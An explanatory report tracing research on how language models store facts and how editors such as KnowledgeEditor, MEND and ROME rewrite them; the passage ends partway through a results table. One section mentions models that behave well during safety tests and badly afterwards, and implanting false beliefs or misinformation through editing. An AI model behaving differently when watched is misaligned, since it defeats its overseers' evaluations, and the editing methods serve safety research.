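# How knowledge in language models is stored, edited, compared and merged

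## What storing, changing and combining knowledge means in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its answers to factual questions, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. The weights contain no list of facts, so nobody can find the entry for the Eiffel Tower and correct it, as they could in an encyclopaedia.

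Researchers have nevertheless found ways to work on a model's knowledge after training. Knowledge editing changes a model so that it gives different answers about one fact or a chosen set of facts. Model diffing is the search for differences between two models, often two versions of the same one. Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models. All three require some understanding of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

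### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Given the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare name can take several tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The two models they studied, GPT-2 and GPT-J, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers.

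From then on the model maintains one running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. In the Llama-style model of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds a vector of its own to the stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

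hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the stream at one position after layer l, aₗ the contribution of attention and mₗ that of the MLP.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. It weights each earlier position by how well it matches the current one, then adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the current position's vector. Information only moves forwards, so the vector at "Tower" can take in information from "The" and "Eiffel", but not from "is in", which comes later.

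The MLP layer works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it computes

m = W₂ · g(W₁ · x)

where x is the vector from the stream, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and g is a simple function that damps weak signals. (Many recent models use a third matrix.) The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that the same calculation is a sum over neurons. Each neuron has one vector in W₁, which detects a pattern in the input, and one in W₂, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the strength of the match. On this reading the layer works like a memory: a pattern goes in and associated content comes out. Editing researchers speak of a key, the vector that identifies a subject such as the Eiffel Tower inside the layer, and a value, the vector that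 the layer returns for it.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer combines the two into a signal for the person, and that signal brings in stored associations that were not in the prompt, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position (here, the token "in") and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "Paris" gets most of the probability, the model will usually output "Paris", append it to the text and repeat the process for the next token.

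To find out where such an answer comes from, Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model completed correctly, and blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. From these and further tests they infer three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the representation of its last token ("Tower"). Then the words that express the relation ("is in") pass their information to the last position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of the predictions, so it is the usual route in those two models but not the only one. The LessWrong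 post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that because "is in" comes after "Tower", the layers at "Tower" write much more about the tower than just its city.

### Weights, activations and further training

A language model's weights stay the same whatever text it is processing. Its activations are the vectors it computes as it processes the text, including the residual stream, and they change with the text. While a model is completing a cake recipe, its weights still link the Eiffel Tower with Paris, but that link plays no part in the activations. Beckmann compares the weights to a person's standing beliefs and the activations to the beliefs that are active at a given moment.

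A model's weights, activations and answers can change separately, which makes it hard to say when its knowledge has changed. Reordering the neurons of an MLP layer, while keeping each neuron's input and output weight vectors together, moves almost every weight in that layer without changing any answers, because the layer adds up its neurons' outputs and the order of addition does not matter. A prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome can change the activations and the answer without changing any weights.

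Two models may give equally firm answers through different internal processes. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited the 48-layer GPT-2 XL to complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany" instead of "South Africa". Before the edit, the first token pointing to South Africa entered the ten most likely continuations at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely continuation at layer 24. They take this gap as a sign that the model processes the new fact differently from the old one. This is a single case, but testing only the model's answers would not have revealed the difference.

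Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a very large, general collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on new, usually narrower data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a second model as large as the first.

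A cheaper method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation). They freeze an existing weight matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it, so that the layer computes

W₀x + BAx

where B and A are two long, thin matrices. The saving is large. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a B and an A of rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. With rank 4 in part of the attention weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

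A small trainable addition like this is called an adapter. Hu and colleagues used that word only for an older technique that inserts extra layers and slows the model down, but its usage has widened, and *BaLoRA* (2026) applies it to the LoRA matrices themselves. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

### Facts and beliefs

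Experiments need facts in a form that a computer can check, usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Researchers turn the subject and relation into a prompt and see whether the model supplies the object. They can test thousands of triples automatically this way. The format suits simple facts best. For an event with several parts, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses several pairs of prompt and answer.

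Many researchers write "belief" where others write "knowledge". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, chose "belief" because philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, and a model's answers may be neither justified nor true. "Belief" also suits experiments in which researchers deliberately make a model wrong. Whether models really have beliefs is disputed, though Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find the description useful for highly capable models. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a working definition in which a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it believes it. This report uses the word in the same sense, without claiming that models experience anything.

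### Editing, diffing and merging

An edit is a change meant to alter only one fact or set of facts. In the best-known example, Meng and colleagues altered a small set of weights in GPT-J so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Model diffing compares the activations or answers of two models. For example, in *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made the same change from Paris to Rome in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, ran one prompt through the model before and after the change, and listed the internal features whose role had changed.

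Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one model. The simplest way is to average each pair of corresponding weights, for example from one copy of a model further trained on medical texts and another further trained on legal texts. Engineers also call it "merging" when they add a LoRA adapter to the weights of the model it was trained with. This only stores the sum W₀ + BA, so the answers are the same as with the adapter kept separate. By contrast, merging two different models produces a third, whose answers nobody can predict just by looking at the original two.

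### Four tests of an edit

Meng and colleagues write on their project page that "knowing differs from saying", because a model can learn to repeat a new sentence without any wider change. Four tests, applied here to an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, are meant to distinguish knowing from saying.

| Test | Other name | Sample question | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reliability | The prompt of the edit itself: "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Rome |
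| Generalization | Paraphrase score | "Which city do I have to visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome |
| Locality | Specificity | "Which city is the Louvre in?" | Paris |
| Portability | (none in common use) | "In which country does the Eiffel Tower stand?" | Italy |

Terms vary from paper to paper. Benz and colleagues, for example, use "locality" to mean that an edit changes few weights, and "specificity" to mean that it leaves other facts unchanged.

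Scores with the same name can also measure different things. On CounterFact, their test set of false facts, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective when the new answer, "Rome", has become more probable than the old one, "Paris". Ren and colleagues require the new answer to be more probable than any other answer. A model that gave "Italy" 40%, "Rome" 5% and "Paris" 4% would pass by the first rule and fail by the second.

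A good locality score means little unless the test questions are close to the edited fact. Editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to change a model's answers about vipers, but much more likely to change its answers about the Louvre. Meng and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single facts. Accuracy on unrelated questions from an older test set fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, whose questions are about subjects that share the old answer, as the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower share Paris, the success rate fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

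Portability measures whether the model also draws the consequences of the new fact. It is the hardest of the four to define. Ren and colleagues include in it other names for the subject, causal consequences and the relation in reverse, and they note that many studies leave the test out. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) applies a related check to whole passages. For example, a passage that fits the edit describes the tower as a symbol of Italian culture.

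A sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not settle every consequence. It leaves open whether Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower there or somebody moved it later. It also leaves open how the model should now answer questions about the famous tower in Paris. A tester will want a new answer if they regard that as a consequence of the edit, and the old answer if they regard it as unrelated. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, address this by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the new claim is true, with background and implications, before they change the model.

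### Why change or compare what a model knows

The oldest reason for editing a model is to keep its answers correct. Facts change after training ends, some answers were wrong from the start, and retraining a large model to fix a few of them is expensive. The thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates editing with an update that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. The model should then also name Akshata Murty as the prime minister's spouse and still name Jeremy Hunt as chancellor. All three answers went out of date in July 2024, when the government changed. Meng and colleagues warn that people could also use editing tools to plant misinformation in a model.

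Other uses require a model to believe something false. To prevent misuse, developers could replace a model's hazardous knowledge, such as a step in making a weapon, with a plausible falsehood. False beliefs could also help with safety testing, because a model that detects a test may behave well during it and badly afterwards. Sutradhar and Roger describe making the model believe that it is not being evaluated, then observing what it does. Researchers also implant beliefs to simulate conditions that do not exist yet. These uses require more than a new answer to one prompt, since a model that repeated the claim while its other behaviour still reflected the truth would make the experiment invalid.

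People merge several specialized models in the hope of combining their abilities without having to collect all the training data and train a new model from scratch.

Diffing is useful after any of these changes, and after ordinary fine-tuning, because the people who update a model may not know what they changed unintentionally. For example, Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned models on documents about a single false fact. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's, but they became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

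## 2019 to 2021: the first evidence that facts sit in the weights, and the first editors

### Filling in the blank

Researchers had to find out which facts a model held before they could edit them. The best-known early test used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, unlike the GPT models, which continue a text. A researcher can therefore hide "Florence" in "Dante was born in Florence" and see which word BERT predicts.

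In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) collected about 51,000 facts in this form in a dataset called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Most were triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the researchers wrote one sentence template by hand for each Wikidata relation. The answer had to be a single token. Without any training for the task, each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and a fact counted as known if the right word came first.

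The larger of two BERT models ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. Petroni and colleagues compared it with a program that extracts facts from text, which scored 33.8%. They gave the program sentences that stated the facts and helped it match names to database entries, while BERT had neither form of help. Always giving the most common answer for the relation, regardless of the subject, scores 22.0%, about two-thirds of BERT's score. BERT did best on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) and almost always failed on dates of birth (1.4%).

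Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. Its accuracy rose with how often the answer appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did. Later researchers trained models on invented facts to better control what the training text contained.

The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Petroni and colleagues found both better and worse templates for some relations, and argued that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows. A model may know a fact even when it answers wrongly, but it can also answer correctly by an accident of the prompt. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two altered versions of LAMA. One inserts a negation into each sentence. The other puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can [blank]", and uses only questions that the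 larger BERT had answered correctly. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped sharply after changes of this kind, and BERT could guess some answers from shallow cues in the prompt. A person who knows that birds fly would still say so after reading the word "talk". A single prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the weights hold, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) still lists sensitivity to phrasing among the obstacles to using language models as databases.

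### Questions without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, asked ordinary questions instead. They fine-tuned each model in T5, a family of Google models that take text as input and produce text as output, on pairs of questions and answers. Most question-answering systems of the time looked up documents first, but T5 received only the question. This is called closed-book question answering, after exams taken without books. Accuracy on held-out questions typically stopped rising after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the models how to answer and that most of the facts came from pretraining.

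Larger T5 models answered more questions correctly. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million weights to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. Extra pretraining, in which the model restored names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences, raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. On Natural Questions, a collection of web searches, the best T5 model scored 35.2%, compared with 41.5% for the best system that could consult documents.

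Automatic marking made these scores too low. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the marking program had rejected and found that only 62% were wrong. Of the rest, some were worded differently from the answer key, some were correct answers missing from the key, and some were for questions with no fixed answer, such as one about the "latest version" of a program. After correcting for these errors, they estimated the accuracy on Natural Questions at 57.8%.

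A model may answer a question wrongly even if its weights contain the fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that BART, a model of a similar type, had trouble remembering details and also had trouble answering questions about what it did remember. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that their method could not guarantee that a model learned a particular fact, and that it offered no way to update or remove one.

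### MLP layers as key-value memories

These tests looked only at answers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. They wrote the layer's calculation as

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

This is the sum over neurons from the previous section. Each kᵢ is a row of the first weight matrix and scores the input against one pattern, and f sets negative scores to zero. Each vᵢ is the matching vector from the second matrix. Geva and colleagues call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, but later work uses "key" differently. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the scores keys, and editing researchers usually use "key" for the whole set of scores that a subject such as the Eiffel Tower produces.

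To find out what the patterns were, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key they retrieved the 25 passages from the training data with the highest scores, each cut off at the word where the score was measured. Graduate students looked for patterns the passages shared and found at least one for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers were more often about topics, such as television programmes.

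The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top word matched the word that followed the key's highest-scoring passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. A layer's output usually depended on more than one value. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value.

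The experiment supports describing an MLP layer as a memory for patterns in text, but it did not test facts. It also suggests that editing could be difficult, because an output that sums hundreds of values has no single entry to correct.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts. In the terms above, a neuron is one key and its value. The smaller BERT model has 36,864 of them.

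Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is [blank]". For each neuron, Dai and colleagues set the activation to zero and raised it in 20 steps to w̄, the level it normally reaches on that prompt. At each step they measured how much a small further increase would change P, the probability of "Dublin". The neuron's score approximates

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1 as the activation rises. The integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the total change in the probability of "Dublin" when this one neuron goes from off to its normal level.

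A neuron can score highly because of the prompt's grammar or wording. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for about nine phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. An average of 4.1 neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. By comparison, setting the most active neurons to zero lowered it by only 1.5%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland responded most strongly to web sentences that stated this, and only weakly to sentences that mentioned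 both names without stating it.

Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing these neurons. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each neuron's value vector and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded.

Three years later, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. The researchers looked for neurons that control the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one for the singular and one for the plural. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was as localized as facts, and in the same layers. Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "several" less likely, and also "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but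 occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect how often words occur together, and that the MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

They also found that switching the neurons off changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammar tests. For facts, they cited an evaluation in which editing through knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

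The criticism doesn't challenge the measured effects on probabilities, but it weakens the inference from "these neurons affect the answer" to "these neurons store the fact". If switching off a neuron makes "Dublin" less likely, that neuron may be one of many contributors, and it may respond to words that usually accompany "Dublin". Researchers still use the idea. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text.

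### Fine-tuning with a limit on the weights

The first editors did not need to find a fact's neurons. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) tried to change chosen facts while keeping all the others. They replaced the object of each chosen fact with another of the same kind, for example changing the location of the Della Pia Glacier from Antarctica to Asia. They trained the model on one phrasing of a question about the fact and tested it on another.

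Ordinary fine-tuning to change some facts badly damaged a model's knowledge of others. Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT on the original facts until it answered 50.5% of them correctly, then fine-tuned its last layer on 32 changed facts. The model gave the new answer for 82.5% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to 1.1%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Their remedy was to limit how far the weights could move:

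minimize L(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖∞ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones and L for the error on the changed facts. The condition means that no single weight may move by more than δ. The researchers wanted to limit the error on the unchanged facts, but checking all of those during training takes a lot of computation, so they limited the change in the weights instead. This assumes that a model whose weights have barely moved will give mostly the same answers.

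With this limit, fine-tuning the last layer on 32 changed facts gave 77.8% accuracy on those facts and 43.4% on the rest. Accuracy was lower with 512 changed facts, where the best of the three layers tested reached 72.9% on the changed facts and only 21.1% on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues also tested FaE, a model that combines a transformer with a separate, directly editable table of facts. Editing the table alone produced the new answer for only 46.9% of the changed facts, because the table now conflicted with what the weights had learned. The researchers had to fine-tune weights as well to reach 75%.

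### Networks that predict the edit

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, to edit a language model. Their KnowledgeEditor takes a question, the model's current answer and the desired answer, and predicts a change to the model's weight matrices.

The editor first turns the three pieces of text into one vector. It also receives the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the new answer. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights along this gradient. KnowledgeEditor rescales the gradient entry by entry, adds a correction, and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1. A number near 0 leaves that weight matrix nearly unchanged. The language model needs no special preparation.

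De Cao and colleagues train the editor on many edits, lowering the error on the new answer while limiting how much the model's output probabilities change on other questions. Zhu and colleagues instead limit changes in the weights. De Cao and colleagues chose to limit output changes because a tiny change in the weights can alter many answers. When they trained the same editor with a limit on weight changes, the edited model kept only 46.7% of its other answers on a question-answering test, compared with 98.7% with the limit on output changes.

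The table gives their results for BART on that test. "Generalization" is the share of machine-made paraphrases that received the new answer.

| Method | Efficacy | Locality | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100.0% | 67.6% | 97.8% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers (Zhu and colleagues) | 80.7% | 95.6% | 76.4% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7% | 98.7% | 86.5% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 94.1% | 98.6% | 91.2% |

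Plain fine-tuning was best at making the model give the new answer, but it also changed nearly a third of the other answers. Training KnowledgeEditor with paraphrases improved its generalization and barely worsened its other results.

The editor could change any part of the model, and its largest changes were to weights that determine which tokens the model attends to. This fits poorly with the idea that facts are stored in the MLP layers, but does not refute it, because an editor may change an answer by redirecting attention without changing the weights that store the fact. De Cao and colleagues did not settle the question.

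### MEND and the cost of predicting a gradient

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed an editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), to work on much larger models. MEND trains small networks to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better edit.

The difficulty is that a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and so does its gradient. Even the simplest network that reads all of those entries and outputs a very restricted edit would need about two trillion weights of its own.

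MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input u by a matrix W to get y = Wu. Changing the weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th number in y, and it does so in proportion to the j-th number in u. If δ records how the error changes with each number in y, the gradient for that weight is δᵢuⱼ. The whole gradient is therefore

∇W = δuᵀ

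a table of products of two vectors. Mathematicians call this a rank-1 matrix. The two vectors contain 20,000 numbers between them, and those numbers determine all 100 million entries. A text with several tokens gives one such product per token, and the full gradient is their sum.

An edit with MEND then takes four steps:

1. Run the question through the model and record u for each matrix to be edited.
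2. Compute δ from the error on the desired answer.
3. Feed u and δ into the small editing network, which returns two new vectors, ũ and δ̃.
4. Replace W with W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size learned in training.

Before training, the editing networks return u and δ unchanged, so MEND performs an ordinary fine-tuning step. Training rewards edits that carry over to a rephrased question and penalizes edits that change the output for a randomly chosen, unrelated question. Training takes less than a day on a single graphics processor for a model with more than 10 billion weights.

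In one example, Mitchell and colleagues changed a small T5 model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, and its answer to "Who is the UK PM?" changed too. In another, they corrected the name of Mexico's president, but the model then wrongly gave the same name for the vice president.

On the 11-billion-weight T5, MEND's success rate, averaged over the edited question and its paraphrases, was 89%. KnowledgeEditor, which had done well on small models, scored only 4%. Plain fine-tuning scored 87% with equally little loss of accuracy on other questions, so MEND's advantage over it was small. The advantage was clearer on GPT-J, where MEND scored 88%, while fine-tuning scored 80% and did four times as much damage to the model's predictions on other text. However, the GPT-J edits taught the model a chosen ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage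 rather than a fact.

MEND can also combine edits by adding their weight changes together. On BART, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 edits made at once.

### Whether updated beliefs agree with each other

In the 2021 paper on model beliefs mentioned in the previous section, Hase and colleagues added tests of logical consistency to the existing tests of generalization and locality. For example, if an edit makes a model classify "vipers are vertebrates" as true, the model should also classify "vipers have backbones" as true.

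They also trained the editor with a new objective, SLAG (Sequential, Local, and Generalizing updates), which includes several updates in a row so that the editor learns to work on a model it has already changed. They found that ordinary fine-tuning performed surprisingly well, but that trained editors could beat it in harder settings.

Hase and colleagues drew belief graphs to show the side effects of updating a model's beliefs. Each point is a statement, and an arrow runs from one statement to another if changing the model's belief in the first also changes its belief in the second. This side effect may be welcome when the statements are logically related, but it is damage when they are unrelated. They concluded that models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, though updates could correct false beliefs and make the remaining ones much more consistent.

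### The position at the end of 2021

By the end of 2021, researchers had good evidence that language models could recall many facts without looking them up in documents, and that larger models recalled more. Many also thought the facts were probably stored in the MLP layers, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the editing methods did not depend on it. Mitchell and colleagues applied MEND to MLP weights near the end of the model, or near the ends of its encoder and decoder, regardless of which fact they were editing. In their 2022 editor, ROME, Meng and colleagues tried to choose where to edit by first tracing where the model recalls a fact.

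Longer chains of consequences were almost untested. Zhu and colleagues left reasoning over several edited facts to future work, and Dai and colleagues called it an open question whether a transformer can use its stored knowledge in reasoning. The locality tests were also easy because they mostly used random questions, which would seldom reveal a mistake like the one about Mexico's vice president.

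Nobody knew whether the editors would keep working over a long series of edits, either. KnowledgeEditor and MEND learn to edit one particular set of weights, and every edit changes those weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) lists difficulty with successive edits as a limitation of both, and of the later MALMEN, which can change thousands of facts at once.

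## From 2022: rewriting a single fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite one fact at a time, in a layer they chose by tracing where GPT models recall facts. Later in 2022 they extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit. Much of the later debate about whether an edit really changes a fact concerns these two methods.

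### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages a model's input until the model loses a fact, then repairs one internal vector at a time to see which repairs bring the fact back. It runs the same prompt three times. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the runs are:

1. **Clean.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
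2. **Corrupted.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. **Corrupted with restoration.** They repeat the second run, but at one token position and one layer they put back the vector saved from the clean run. The model then carries on from there without further interference.

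Two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run. A large indirect effect means that the restored vector carries information the model needs for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 of 48 and at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects. This was expected, because the model computes its answer from them, but the effect at the subject was a new finding.

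Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the MLP layers and of attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They also restored a clean vector in a low layer while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost their effect, so their vectors matter mainly because of how the MLP layers above process them.

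From this, the researchers proposed much the same route from subject to answer as the first section describes, with the stored properties coming from the model's middle MLP layers. They also conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact equally well. If so, an editor can pick one and write the new fact there.

Researchers using this method usually restore several neighbouring MLP layers together, often five or ten, which can give misleading results. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, applied tracing to models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Restoring ten layers at a time gave two peaks, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. When they tested one layer at a time, no MLP layer accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect. They concluded that the later peak was a sum of many small contributions, not a second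 place where the model looks up the fact.

### ROME's rank-one update

ROME changes W, the second weight matrix of one MLP layer. It treats W as a memory that maps keys to values, and adds one new key-value pair to it.

The key k* represents the subject. To compute it, ROME runs the model on short texts that begin with random words and end with the subject's name, and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. It then averages these vectors to get k*, which makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

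The value v* represents the new fact. Before changing any weights, ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer's output at that position. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower after the edit changes its location to Rome.

The last step is to find a matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V, the problem is

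minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs. Writing Ŵ = W + Δ, any change Δ then adds exactly ‖ΔK‖² to the error. So the task is to make ‖ΔK‖² as small as possible while Δk* equals the shortfall v* − Wk*. Solving this with Lagrange multipliers, collected in a vector Λ, gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Therefore

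Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This is a rank-one matrix, like a single-token gradient in MEND. C is the covariance matrix of the old keys (without subtracting their mean), and it records which directions are common among them. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Some later summaries leave C out. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the formula without it and write that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. Their formula is the special case where C is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.

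### A worked example

As an example of that special case, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. Let the subject's key be (0.8, 0.6) and the wanted value (0, 1).

The layer currently returns (0.8, 0.6), so the shortfall is (0, 1) − (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.8, 0.4). The key has length 1, so the denominator is 1, and Δ is the shortfall times the key:

Δ = [[−0.64, −0.48], [0.32, 0.24]]

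Adding Δ to W makes the layer return exactly (0, 1) for the subject, but it can also change the output for other keys. The output for another key shifts by the shortfall multiplied by that key's overlap (dot product) with the edited key. The key (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.8, so its output shifts by (−0.64, 0.32). The key (−0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its overlap is 0 and its output does not change. Locality therefore depends on how much other subjects' keys overlap with the edited one.

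Suppose that the old keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The full formula still returns (0, 1) for the subject, but the shift for the common key (1, 0) shrinks to about (−0.31, 0.15), while the shift for the rare key (0, 1) grows from (−0.48, 0.24) to about (−0.92, 0.46). The total squared error over the five old keys falls from 2.34 to 1.54. The covariance matrix reduces the total damage by moving it to directions that are rare in ordinary text.

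The formula can also cause a model to collapse. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make a model locate China in Antarctica, with a prompt that began with "China", a single token. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. The formula's denominator and the size of the weight change were both about a thousand times outside their normal range. Changing the location of Sri Lanka, whose name takes several tokens, caused no such collapse.

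### CounterFact and the first scores

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because the new answers in existing tests were often likely even before the model was edited. It contains 21,919 false facts whose new answers are improbable before the edit. A typical record has two rewordings, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and three openings for free text. The table gives the success rates on 7,500 of these edits, each made separately in GPT-2 XL.

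| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
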